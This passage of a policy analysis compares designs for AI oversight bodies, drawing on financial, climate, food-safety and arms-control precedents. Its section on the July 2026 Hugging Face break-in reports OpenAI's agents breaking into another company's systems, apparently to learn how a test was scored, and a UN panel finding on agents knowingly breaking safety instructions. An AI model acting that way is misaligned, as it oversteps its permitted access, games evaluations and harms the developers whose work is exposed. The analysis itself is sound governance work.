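The council used the first power on four companies, AIG, Prudential, GE Capital and MetLife, and none is still under that supervision. It released GE Capital in 2016 after the company shrank, and later released AIG and Prudential. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down the decision, partly because the council had ignored the cost to the company. The council's insurance expert had voted against designating MetLife, but the other members outvoted him. A cybersecurity agency on an AI council could easily be outvoted on its own subject in the same way.

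The second power has a somewhat better record. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not find a majority to reform money market funds, which savers had rushed to withdraw money from in 2008. The council published draft recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted reforms in 2014. The council's pressure probably helped, although the reforms did not prevent another run on some of these funds in March 2020.

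The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the council in 2012 for giving the public too little information about its decisions. In 2016 it found that the council is responsible for responding to threats to the whole system but for the most part can only recommend action. It suggested that Congress consider changing the council's powers to match its mission.

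An AI coordinator could copy the rule that recipients must adopt a recommendation or explain why they refused, which takes little effort and leaves a public record. The British forum has no such rule, so its members could all decide that companion chatbots were somebody else's responsibility without having to explain why.

### Which regulators have power over developers

The five subjects differ a great deal in how well existing regulators cover them. This is the position in the UK.

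| Subject | Power over those who use AI | Power over those who develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | EHRC for discrimination; ICO for workers' data | ICO, where the developer handles personal data |
| Mental health | Health regulators for clinics; Ofcom for some online services | Medical devices regulator, if the product has a medical purpose |
| Warfare | The Ministry of Defence, over its own forces | No outside regulator; the ministry can set contract terms |
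| Surveillance | ICO, for police and companies | ICO, where the developer handles personal data |
| Cybersecurity | Sector regulators, for services such as energy and water | No regulator of models; the AI Security Institute tests them by agreement |

Mental health has the strongest regulator, because a company must satisfy it before selling a medical device. But a company can avoid that regulator by offering a general chatbot and making no medical claims, a gap the FDA's advisers also encountered in the United States. In the UK the chatbot might then fall to Ofcom, whose remit does not clearly cover it either.

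In surveillance, a regulator's power over a developer can be slow to take effect. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, a US company that collected photographs from social media for police searches, and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview argued that the ICO had no jurisdiction, and an appeal tribunal did not rule for the ICO on that point until October 2025.

On employment, the AI Act will go further than UK law once its duties on high-risk systems apply, because it will place requirements directly on the companies that make recruitment software. Neither deals with job losses. Employers may lawfully replace clerks with software, so inspectors have no offence to investigate, and job losses are more a matter for statisticians and ministers.

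This approach suits warfare least, because the agency with power over military AI also uses it. The EU AI Act excludes military systems. The UK has a treaty duty to check whether new weapons are lawful, but the Ministry of Defence carries out that check itself. A coordinator that relied on existing regulators would therefore have no independent regulator to work with on military AI.

Cybersecurity has capable agencies with little authority over models. They can warn, advise and help victims. Prosecutors can act after a crime, and the US Justice Department's new task force coordinates that work. But no UK regulator can stop a developer from releasing a model that is good at breaking into networks. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and science proposed a regulator that could pause risky training, require independent checks of safety claims and prohibit a release,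 according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The AI Security Institute would stay separate and supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks the country should accept.

This regulator would be narrower than the one the human rights committee wants and would fit better with the existing ones. It would deal with developers, while the EHRC, the ICO and the others kept their powers over users. But it would do little for the families wrongly suspected of leaving the country, because the fault lay in the travel data and in how officials used it. An existing regulator with a clear duty to inspect benefit systems and enough money to do it would have helped them more.

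## Risks that belong to several panels or to none

However a founder divides the work, some risks will belong to several groups and some to none. Warfare is the largest gap so far, because the UN's scientific panel on AI is allowed to examine only non-military uses.

The United Nations states in its FAQ that the scientific panel's remit excludes warfare. It doesn't explain why, but the voting record suggests a reason governments wanted the exclusion. The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms in August 2025 without a vote. In December it passed a resolution on military AI that did little more than arrange a three-day informal discussion, and five countries, including the United States and Russia, still voted against it. The US delegation feared it would be a first step towards a global governance regime, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military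 Use of AI*. The panel would probably have lost its unanimous support if its remit had included warfare.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe a "clear separation" within the UN between military and civilian AI. Governments had also been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and were cautious about acting in other forums before those talks finished. The separation is now routine. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved, by 79 votes to 57, a Russian resolution on AI that also expressly excludes military uses (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

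The exclusion is defensible, because most military test reports are classified and a panel that assesses published research could have written only a thin chapter on warfare.

### Where governments discuss military AI

The oldest talks concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that 128 countries have ratified. Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has held most of the discussions. The group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to draft the elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether the agreement would be legally binding.

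Much of the drafting has been an argument about what the group should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. Most states wanted to delete it, because a weapon that only injures people or destroys buildings might otherwise escape the rules. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and attack targets, since a broader one might include guided missiles. Bruun and her co-authors attribute these seemingly technical disputes to the states' interests in how broad the group's work should be.

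The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. By then the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from its draft. Later proposals were slower and weaker. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted a draft treaty in 2027. In October the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended on 21 November with an agreement only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (Anews, 2026, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*).

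Most states wanted more than extended talks. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 countries voted for a resolution calling for negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

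The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can take up issues that the consensus rule blocks, though its resolutions do not bind governments. In December 2025 it voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine opposed, according to the United Nations. In June 2026 it held a three-day exchange on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend, that Russia's representative opposed any binding measure, and that participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. In the autumn debate the United States said that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

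The Netherlands and South Korea started a third process outside the UN, a series of summits on responsible military AI. Governments at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, drew up 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, still fewer than the 60 or more that endorsed the previous text in Seoul. Neither the United States nor China signed. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, thought it unclear whether there would be another summit, but governments now plan one in Nairobi in April 2027.

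### One model with civilian and military users

Separate forums for military and civilian AI work only if somebody can tell the two apart. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that at the previous review conference in 2021 it was unclear how far limits should reach, because both soldiers and civilians use AI. General-purpose models have made the distinction harder to draw, since a company can sell the same model to a bank to summarise customer complaints and to an army to summarise intelligence reports.

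The UN panel's September finding about agents that knowingly break safety instructions is a good example. It concerns how developers train models, so it applies to agents that order ammunition for an army as well as to agents that order supplies for an office. But the panel cannot study what would happen in an army, where a mistake may kill people and officers may have little time to notice it.

Some military uses also fall outside the talks on autonomous weapons. Klare notes that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. A system that suggests targets to people, who then decide whether to attack, is not an autonomous weapon on the usual definition. The remaining forums are the General Assembly's exchanges and the summits, and neither has a standing group of experts. The summits had a temporary expert commission,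 which published its advice in September 2025. In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a dedicated process for all military AI, and governments have so far held one three-day meeting.

Police use of autonomous weapons raises the same problem outside the military. The Geneva group works mainly on the law of armed conflict. At the General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, many states welcomed the chance to discuss autonomous weapons used by police or armed groups. A police drone that picks its own targets is both a weapon and a non-military use of AI, so the Geneva group and the UN panel could both take it up, or each could reasonably leave it to the other.

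### One complaint, four designs

Suppose a call-centre company gives its managers an AI assistant that records calls, reads staff messages, gives each employee a daily mood score and recommends whom to dismiss. An employee with depression loses her job after weeks of low scores, and she complains. The table shows what would probably happen under each design, using the UK as the example for existing regulators. A hand-over means that one body passes all or part of the case to another, which has to start reading from the beginning.

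| Design | Who receives the case | Who decides | Hand-overs | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel per subject | The employment panel | The parent body, which can only recommend | 3: to the mental health panel, the surveillance panel and the plenary | How the parts of the system work together |
| Division by type of work | The response group, as an incident | The parent body, which can only recommend | 4: to the testing, effects and prevention groups, then the plenary | Her illness and her rights at work, if no group has an expert on them |
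| One body with temporary groups | The secretariat, for the plenary's agenda | The plenary, which can only recommend | 2: to a temporary group and back | Later versions of the software |
| Existing regulators with a coordinator | Whichever body she writes to | The ICO on her data; an employment tribunal on the dismissal | None, unless one regulator refers her to another | Harm that breaks no law; the software's maker |

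Subject panels make it easiest for her to see where to go, but each panel could reach a reasonable decision and the result could still be bad. The surveillance panel might accept the recording if staff know about it. The mental health panel might consider the score crude but harmless if managers use it only to offer support. The employment panel might accept software that only advises. None of them would have assessed the combined system, in which a crude score leads to a dismissal.

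If panels were divided by type of work, the case might never start. One dismissal does not look like an incident, and the response group could reasonably wait until dozens of people had complained. If the case did start, the testers would at least find out whether the mood scores were accurate, which the employee could not do alone.

A temporary group would deal best with a case that combines mental health, employment and privacy risks, because a psychiatrist, a labour lawyer and a privacy specialist would read the same file. But a plenary with an annual report to finish is unlikely to form a group for a case at one call centre. Such cases would probably have to wait until the plenary chose workplace monitoring as a theme.

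Regulators need the fewest hand-overs, mainly because the employee has to find the right bodies and explain her case to each one herself. The EHRC may also decide not to investigate her employer. But this is the only one of the four routes that could bring her compensation, which probably matters more to someone who has lost her job than a well-argued recommendation.

When a risk falls under several panels, a specific law can settle part of the question in advance. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover the analysis of written text. An EU employer could therefore not score an employee's mood from the sound of her voice on calls, but might still be allowed to score it from her messages.

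### Who examined the Hugging Face break-in

Several private and public bodies looked into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or into the industry around it:

- Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.
- OpenAI examined what its agents had done, and published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.
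- METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, studied how the agents behaved. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.
- The UN panel asked what the event implied about people losing control of AI systems.
- The US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).
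- The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that this began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it is not an inquiry into that event.

The private bodies published first. The UN panel's brief came ten weeks after the break-in and is the only published assessment on this list from a public body. Nobody had assigned the case to any of these bodies. Each chose a question that suited its interests or powers, and several asked much the same question about what the agents did and why.

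None of these bodies was responsible for deciding what OpenAI owed to the developers who keep their work on Hugging Face, and none set out to ask whether armed forces use agents trained in the same way. The UN panel is not allowed to ask that, the FTC does not supervise the military, and the private researchers were studying one company's agents.

The UN panel considered the training of the agents the more serious problem, and that problem does not fit neatly under employment, mental health, warfare, surveillance or cybersecurity. A parent body with a panel for each of the five would have sent the case to the cybersecurity panel, the obvious choice, and so to the wrong experts, or at least to only some of the right ones.

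### When responsibility is shared

With so many bodies involved, each can assume that another is handling a risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how responsible seven kinds of actor should be for 24 risks. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds.

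For nearly every risk, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility. They gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most risks. The people affected by AI, such as consumers and employees, mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. One expert wrote that holding them responsible risks "misplacing accountability". The ratings fit the call-centre case, where the employee is harmed most by the software and has the least power to change it.

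Saeri and colleagues argue that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody is responsible because everyone is. The experts did not rate this claim, so it rests on argument alone. Sharing responsibility can also help, because one actor's safeguards may catch problems that another's miss. But the safeguards of the two groups the experts considered most responsible may weaken together, because developers who fear losing a race have a reason to press governments for looser rules.

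The survey is less useful for deciding which group should take a case. It counted governments, regulators and standards bodies as one actor, so it cannot show which of them would drop the employee's complaint. It also asked about responsibility without separating who can act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. In the call centre these could be three different parties. The software company can correct the mood score, the employer ought to stop relying on it, and a regulator that ignores the first complaint lets the practice spread.

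The results show how much the UN panel's exclusion leaves out. The panel can examine cyberattacks by criminals but not the weapons that armies build. The survey treats weapons and cyberattacks as one category, and experts chose it as one of their top three concerns more often than any other risk. Those who rated it put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21 per cent on average if governments and companies take no new measures. These are the beliefs of AI risk specialists, who may worry more than other people, and most came from Europe or North America.

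### A lead panel, a residual remit and a review of boundaries

When a question concerns several panels, the usual remedy is to make one of them the lead panel, responsible for that question. The classification behind the survey handles overlap similarly. Its creators put each risk in the single category that fitted best.

The FDA has long experience of choosing a lead centre for products that are part drug and part device. It assigns each product to the centre responsible for the part with the most important therapeutic effect. A stent that releases a drug goes to the device centre, because its main job is to hold an artery open. A company can propose a centre and ask for a ruling, and if the FDA does not answer within 60 days, the company's proposal stands.

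An AI body could give the lead to the panel responsible for the most serious harm. In the call centre case, that would be the employment panel, because the dismissal did the most damage. The rule works less well for the Hugging Face case, where the training problem became clear only after weeks of investigation. To allow for this, a parent body could let the group that first receives a case keep it until the plenary moves it. The FDA's system also depends on one agency head in charge of all the centres. The UK's regulators have no such head, so they would have to agree on a lead each time.

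A residual remit deals with gaps by giving the parent body, or a committee close to it, anything that no panel covers. Under the EU law that created EFSA, the food safety agency, the Scientific Committee gives opinions both on questions that concern more than one panel and on questions outside every panel's remit. The UN panel's editorial group similarly picks up tasks that nobody has taken.

However, a residual remit extends only as far as the parent body's own, so the UN panel cannot take up warfare even if its editorial group wants to. The General Assembly can discuss both civilian and military AI, but its one exchange on military AI did not make any body responsible for the subject. A body with a residual remit therefore needs some staff and a duty to answer, or the difficult questions it receives will go unanswered.

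Periodic reviews let a parent body move the boundaries between panels, and the evidence for them is mixed. EFSA split one panel in two when it renewed its panels' membership in 2024. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has review conferences, but in 2021 its members sent the question of autonomous weapons back to the expert group, and in 2026 gave the group two more years. Nakamitsu said that disputes over procedure prevented the 2026 conference from reviewing how countries carry out the convention.

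The main difference is that EFSA could redraw its panels without the consent of every government, while any member of the weapons treaty can block a change, including countries that benefit from the present boundaries. A founder who schedules a review should therefore also let a majority decide the outcome. An annual review would suit AI, and the secretariat could prepare for it by keeping a list of the cases that several groups claimed and those that every group declined.

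## How separate groups share findings and settle disagreements

A list of disputed cases shows the secretariat where two groups' work overlaps, but the groups still have to share their findings. The number of pairs that could talk grows much faster than the number of groups, because n groups form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five subject panels make 10 pairs, the UN panel's seven themes make 21, and the twelve sub-committees on Washington State's early list would have made 66. When the state's task force reduced the twelve to eight, it cut the number of groups by a third and the number of pairs by more than half, to 28.

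Most pairs of groups have little to discuss in a normal month, but nobody knows in advance which pair will need to talk. A case like the call-centre employee's needs three groups at once.

A coordinator needs only one link to each group, or twelve links for twelve groups. But every finding then passes through a few people, who have to know enough about each subject to see when a result in one matters to another. A coordinator also needs authority. *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, describes a team that lacked it. The IPCC makes its main decisions at one meeting a year, so its leaders formed an executive team that met monthly, usually online. The team had no formal powers, and others sometimes ignored or overturned its decisions. The reviewers recommended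 an elected executive committee of no more than 12 people, whose jobs would include getting the working groups to communicate.

### Open drafts, shared members and joint groups

The simplest method is to let everyone read everything, as the UN panel does. A group posts its draft, other groups comment by a set date, the authors reply, and somebody checks the replies. Most of the work is in replying. Drafts of the IPCC's 2007 assessment drew about 90,000 comments, of which roughly 37,000 went to the group on impacts, including more than 1,500 on its Asia chapter. The InterAcademy Council thought that this stretched the authors' ability to reply thoughtfully. It proposed that editors pick out the most serious comments for a detailed reply, with a short reply to other points of substance and none to corrections of style. An AI panel of 40 people would get far fewer comments, but its members would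 be writing their own chapters while reading everyone else's.

Members who sit on two groups can carry findings between them. The US advisory committee NAIAC put each of its 27 members on two of its five working groups, which created 27 links among 10 pairs of groups, an average of fewer than three per pair. Unless somebody plans the overlaps, some pairs can end up with none. A shared member costs nothing extra to appoint, but she has twice the meetings and passes on only what she understood and thought important. Any conflict of interest she has also extends to both groups.

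In a joint group, members of two or more groups write one text together. This suits questions to which the groups need the same answer, such as how the EU's AI Act and its medical device laws fit together. The main drawback is that a joint group adds to the work of coordination. Adding one to five panels raises the number of pairs of groups that may need to coordinate from 10 to 15, so a parent body should close a joint group as soon as it has finished the text.

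A committee for common methods, such as the Scientific Committee at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), tries to settle how to judge evidence before anyone disputes a finding. The risk is that it adopts a rule that suits one subject but badly hampers work in another. In the IPCC's third assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84 per cent of the references in the physical science report, 59 per cent in the impacts report and 36 per cent in the report on cutting emissions. A rule that allowed only such articles would have excluded few of the first report's sources but most of the third's. AI panels would differ in the same way, since a surveillance panel would work largely from contracts and deployment records, which journals do not review.

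A better rule would let every group use unpublished sources if it checks and labels them. The IPCC already had that rule in 2007, but when the InterAcademy Council searched the IPCC's reports, it found few sources with the label. Some of the errors in the assessment came from poor handling of unpublished material. A methods committee therefore also needs someone to enforce its rules.

### How a false date got past the glacier experts

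The most famous of those errors was in the impacts group's 2007 report. One paragraph in its 938 pages gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate.

In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*, a 2010 letter to *Science*, Cogley, Kargel, Kaser and colleagues traced the IPCC's 2035 date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. The impacts group had cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which cited a 1999 news story about an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. The next sentence in the IPCC report, about the total area shrinking from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, seems to have been miscopied, probably from a sentence about all the world's glaciers that gave the year as 2350. Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, and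 to vanish by 2035 they would have to lose ice 25 times faster than they did between 1960 and 1999.

RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed out that the IPCC's physical science group included leading glacier specialists, who wrote a 45-page chapter on snow and ice. They could have caught this mistake quickly, and the impacts chapter could have used their projections.

One of those specialists, Georg Kaser of the University of Innsbruck, did notice. Hood's *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (2010) reports that he told the news agency AFP he had warned colleagues in late 2006, months before publication. But a lead author of the Asia chapter said in a newspaper interview that Kaser had not contacted him or any of the other authors, according to Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010), a post on a blog critical of the IPCC.

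Kaser also gave a more mundane explanation that probably matters more. Glaciologists preferred to work on the physical science report, which came out in February 2007, so they were busy with it when the impacts report, which came out that April, needed readers. Writers at RealClimate also thought too few people with relevant experience had seen the text.

The formal review gave the authors more chances. The InterAcademy Council went through the record of comments and found that six experts had reviewed the passage in the first draft without criticising it. The second draft drew twelve expert comments on that section, two of them on the faulty passage:

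- One reviewer saw that the glaciers could not both disappear and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres. The authors changed nothing, and noted that they had "missed to clarify this one".
- Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get hold of the papers.

India's government separately asked for a source for a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary. The authors cut back the text in the summary but left the claim in the chapter. Each chapter also had review editors, who were meant to ensure that authors dealt with comments properly, and they let both replies stand. The review editors were not independent either, because the report's leaders had chosen them. The IPCC (2010) acknowledged "poorly substantiated estimates" in January 2010, almost three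 years after publication.

The specialists were entitled to read the draft, but none of them had to. The UN panel's open drafts work the same way, and its July report still included the misleading sentence about the FDA and chatbots. The InterAcademy Council noted that the best reviewers are sometimes the authors of another working group's report. A parent body could make this kind of review mandatory by naming one reader for each chapter from the group that knows the borrowed subject best. If an employment panel writes that a model can do most of an accountant's work, someone from the group that tests models should have to approve that sentence. This would take an afternoon per chapter. The reader also has to be free at the right time, and the InterAcademy Council suggested that the IPCC might publish its physical science report a year or two before the others.

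### A common scale for confidence

A minister who reads several groups' reports needs to know how sure each group is of its findings. The IPCC gave its three working groups shared guidance on expressing uncertainty for the 2007 assessment, but each applied it differently.

| Working group | Scale it mainly used | Example | What the example means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | Likelihood | "Extremely likely" | More than a 95 per cent probability |
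| Impacts | Confidence | "High confidence" | About an 8 in 10 chance of being correct |
| Cutting emissions | Level of understanding | "High agreement, much evidence" | Many studies, and experts agree; no number |

Under the guidance, "high confidence" was meant for findings with expert agreement and plentiful evidence, but authors could also use a numerical scale whenever they thought it appropriate. The impacts group attached "high confidence" to a warning, based on a few unpublished studies, that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. The group also gave "very high confidence" to a statement that some future impacts of climate change would harm nearly all European regions. That statement is too vague to disprove, so its rating is of little use to readers.

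The InterAcademy Council recommended that all three groups rate the amount of evidence and the level of agreement, and add probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence. It also recommended that authors explain how they arrived at each rating and state probabilities in numbers as well as words, because readers differ widely over what "very unlikely" means.

The differences between the groups were partly reasonable. Physical scientists can calculate a margin of error for the temperatures they measure, while emissions forecasts depend on how people will respond to prices and policies decades from now. Some researchers argue that probabilities are inappropriate for such forecasts. A common scale therefore has to be usable, honestly, by the group with the weakest evidence, and the scale of evidence and agreement is.

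A common scale for rating evidence would suit AI panels because their evidence takes different forms. A cybersecurity panel can report that a model broke into a practice network in six attempts out of ten, but a labour panel has no comparable number for lost jobs. Both can report how many good studies exist and whether those studies agree. The scale would also make readers less likely to mistake six out of ten for the chance of a real attack.

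### The disagreement over bisphenol A

Groups that read each other's drafts and use the same terms may still reach different conclusions. In April 2023 EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, publicly disagreed about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics that can pass from packaging into food and medicines. Medical Xpress (2023) called the disagreement a "rare public rift" between EU agencies.

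EFSA had lowered its tolerable daily intake of BPA, the amount a person can consume every day for life without harm, by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Its 2021 draft had proposed an even lower figure, 0.04 nanograms, according to *EFSA Significantly Lowers Tolerable Daily Intake of BPA; BfR Disagrees*, a news item on a packaging law website.

The new limit rested mainly on a mouse study, in which the offspring of mothers given bisphenol A had a higher share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. EMA accepted in a joint document with the other agency that the increase was real (EMA, 2023), but the two disagreed over what it meant for people.

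EFSA counted the increase as harmful in itself, because Th17 cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. Toxicologists call such a change an intermediate endpoint, meaning a step that may lead to disease. Both agencies accept intermediate endpoints in principle. The EMA wanted direct evidence that this one causes illness, and said no study in animals or humans had provided it. EFSA thought the evidence as a whole supported the link, and set a lower limit to allow for the remaining doubt.

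The agencies also start from different evidence. The EMA relies mainly on studies that drug companies carry out under set standards before a medicine goes on sale. EFSA was reviewing a substance that people already consume, so it collected all the studies it could find, including academic ones. The EMA pointed out that a large US research programme had found no harm to the immune system at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme had not examined Th17 cells in mice.

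When EFSA and the EMA disagree on a substantial scientific point, EU law requires them to cooperate to resolve it or to give the European Commission a joint document, which they must also publish, explaining the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data. In this case, the EMA commented on EFSA's draft during a public consultation that ended in February 2022, and EFSA answered each comment in writing. The two agencies met in November 2022 but failed to agree, and they published their joint document in spring 2023.

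The joint document narrowed a confusing public argument to how much proof an early warning sign in animals needs and how to calculate a safe dose from it. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, disagreed with EFSA on much the same points, and the two published a similar document. The Commission could then decide while acknowledging that the scientists disagreed, and in December 2024 it banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food.

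AI panels are likely to disagree often about whether to act on intermediate endpoints. A capability evaluation score is one such endpoint, since it shows that a model could do damage, not that it has. A cybersecurity panel would usually act on the score, as EFSA did with the mouse results. A mental health panel used to clinical trials might wait for evidence that patients had become ill. If both panels assessed the same AI companion using the same evidence, one could call it dangerous while the other called the danger unproven.

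Explaining such a difference takes a few pages and a meeting or two, and any parent body could write a duty to do so into its panels' remits. The duty would need a deadline, which the European procedure did not set. The two agencies took more than a year after the consultation ended to produce the joint document, and a developer can release several models in that time.

### A duty to notify

The European rule applies once a disagreement exists. A duty to notify applies earlier, because it makes groups announce what they are working on. The attorney general's memorandum of October 2026 created such a duty for AI cases in the US Justice Department. Prosecutors must notify the new Super Intelligence Task Force (DOJ-SITF) when they seek to open an investigation and again before they charge or settle.

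Under the memorandum, as quoted by National Law Review, prosecutors "should, from time to time at the request of the DOJ-SITF" give these notices, so they owe none without a request. The task force can hardly ask about a case it doesn't know exists, so it would have to request whole categories in advance, such as every fraud case that involves a chatbot.

According to ExecutiveGov, the emergency exception also covers cases where prosecutors risk losing evidence. The task force designs the procedure, which should not slow cases down. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval for anything. The National Law Review article still predicts some delay, since notification tends to slow investigations and the department has dropped approval requirements for certain other cases. It also predicts that defence lawyers will treat the task force as one more place to argue a client's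 case.

Whoever receives the notices can have interests of their own. The new body absorbed the staff and open matters of an earlier Justice Department AI task force, which existed to challenge state AI laws so that companies could innovate without "cumbersome regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It also advises on legislation to promote AI. A prosecutor preparing a case against a developer would therefore notify colleagues responsible for encouraging the industry. Those colleagues wouldn't necessarily interfere, but a parent body can avoid the potential conflict of interest by having its panels notify a secretariat with no policy of its own.

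The same two moments would work for panels. A notice when a group takes up a question lets others say they are already working on it, and a notice before the group adopts a finding lets others object. Each notice is a few lines long. For panels, it would be better to make notification automatic, except in emergencies, because a group rarely knows that its work overlaps with another's. The second notice also has to leave time for a reply. Kaser says he questioned the glacier date a few months before publication, and the impacts group printed it anyway.

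### Whether sharing makes groups agree too soon

Sharing findings could do harm if it leads groups to agree before each has formed its own view. A minister has more reason to believe a conclusion that two panels reached separately than one reached by panels that read each other's drafts every week.

There is little evidence on how separate groups share findings and settle disagreements, and most of it is indirect. The InterAcademy Council cites climate studies that compared ways of asking experts for probabilities. Informal methods, especially those designed to reach consensus, tended to give less weight to extreme outcomes than formal interviews did, so they may understate uncertainty. Those studies are about experts trying to agree, rather than one group reading another's work.

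Having to sign a shared text seems to put more pressure on groups to agree than reading each other's work does. EFSA and the EMA read each other's arguments about bisphenol A for more than a year without converging, and neither had to sign the other's figure. The UN panel's members had to agree on one report, which pulled them towards the middle, as Maria Ressa warned governments. But two agencies with their own laws and long-established methods are much harder to sway than six volunteers who meet the same colleagues every week, so a parent body shouldn't rely on its panels to resist pressure as well.

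As a precaution, AI panels could lodge their first estimates with the secretariat before they open their drafts to each other, much as the UK's pandemic modellers ran their models separately before they agreed a joint statement. The drawback is that an error like the glacier date would go unnoticed for longer, so facts and judgements probably need different treatment. Panels can exchange sources, data and factual claims from the first day, so that specialists can check them and other groups don't repeat mistakes. They can hold back their judgements, such as how likely a serious attack is within five years, until each group has written down its own.

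Recording dissent helps at the end of the process. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes minority views with its opinions, so a member who thinks the risk is higher than the majority does can say so without persuading the others or blocking the text. Readers can then see the range of expert views. Published dissent leaves out views that members gave up during discussion, which is another reason to keep their first estimates.

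A report may also leave out views its authors reject. The InterAcademy Council heard this complaint about the IPCC and recommended that lead authors document the range of views they had considered. It did not think every view deserved equal space or even a full description.

When a panel publishes dissent, a company that dislikes a finding will quote the one member who opposed it. The panel can limit this by printing the vote and the dissenter's reasons next to the finding. A minister then has little reason to worry about one objector out of sixteen who offers no new evidence, but good reason to worry if seven members distrust the same test.

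## Legal and voluntary routes to confidential model information

Panels can only compare evidence they are allowed to see, and developers have good reasons to keep their test results and the weaknesses in their safeguards confidential. Outside experts can lawfully see this information if a law requires the developer to share it or if the developer agrees to. The European Union has a law that applies directly to developers. The United States and the United Kingdom rely mostly on agreements, except when a company needs a regulator's permission to sell a product.

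A founder needs to know who may ask for the information, what the developer must provide, who must keep it secret, and what happens to a company that refuses or an expert who leaks.

### The European Union's powers over developers

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, order the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documents the Act already requires it to keep. The Commission can also demand any other information it needs to check whether the developer complies. Most of the technical documents describe how the developer built and tested the model.

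If the documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the whole Union, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the testers access to the model, which can include its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

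The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or denies access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

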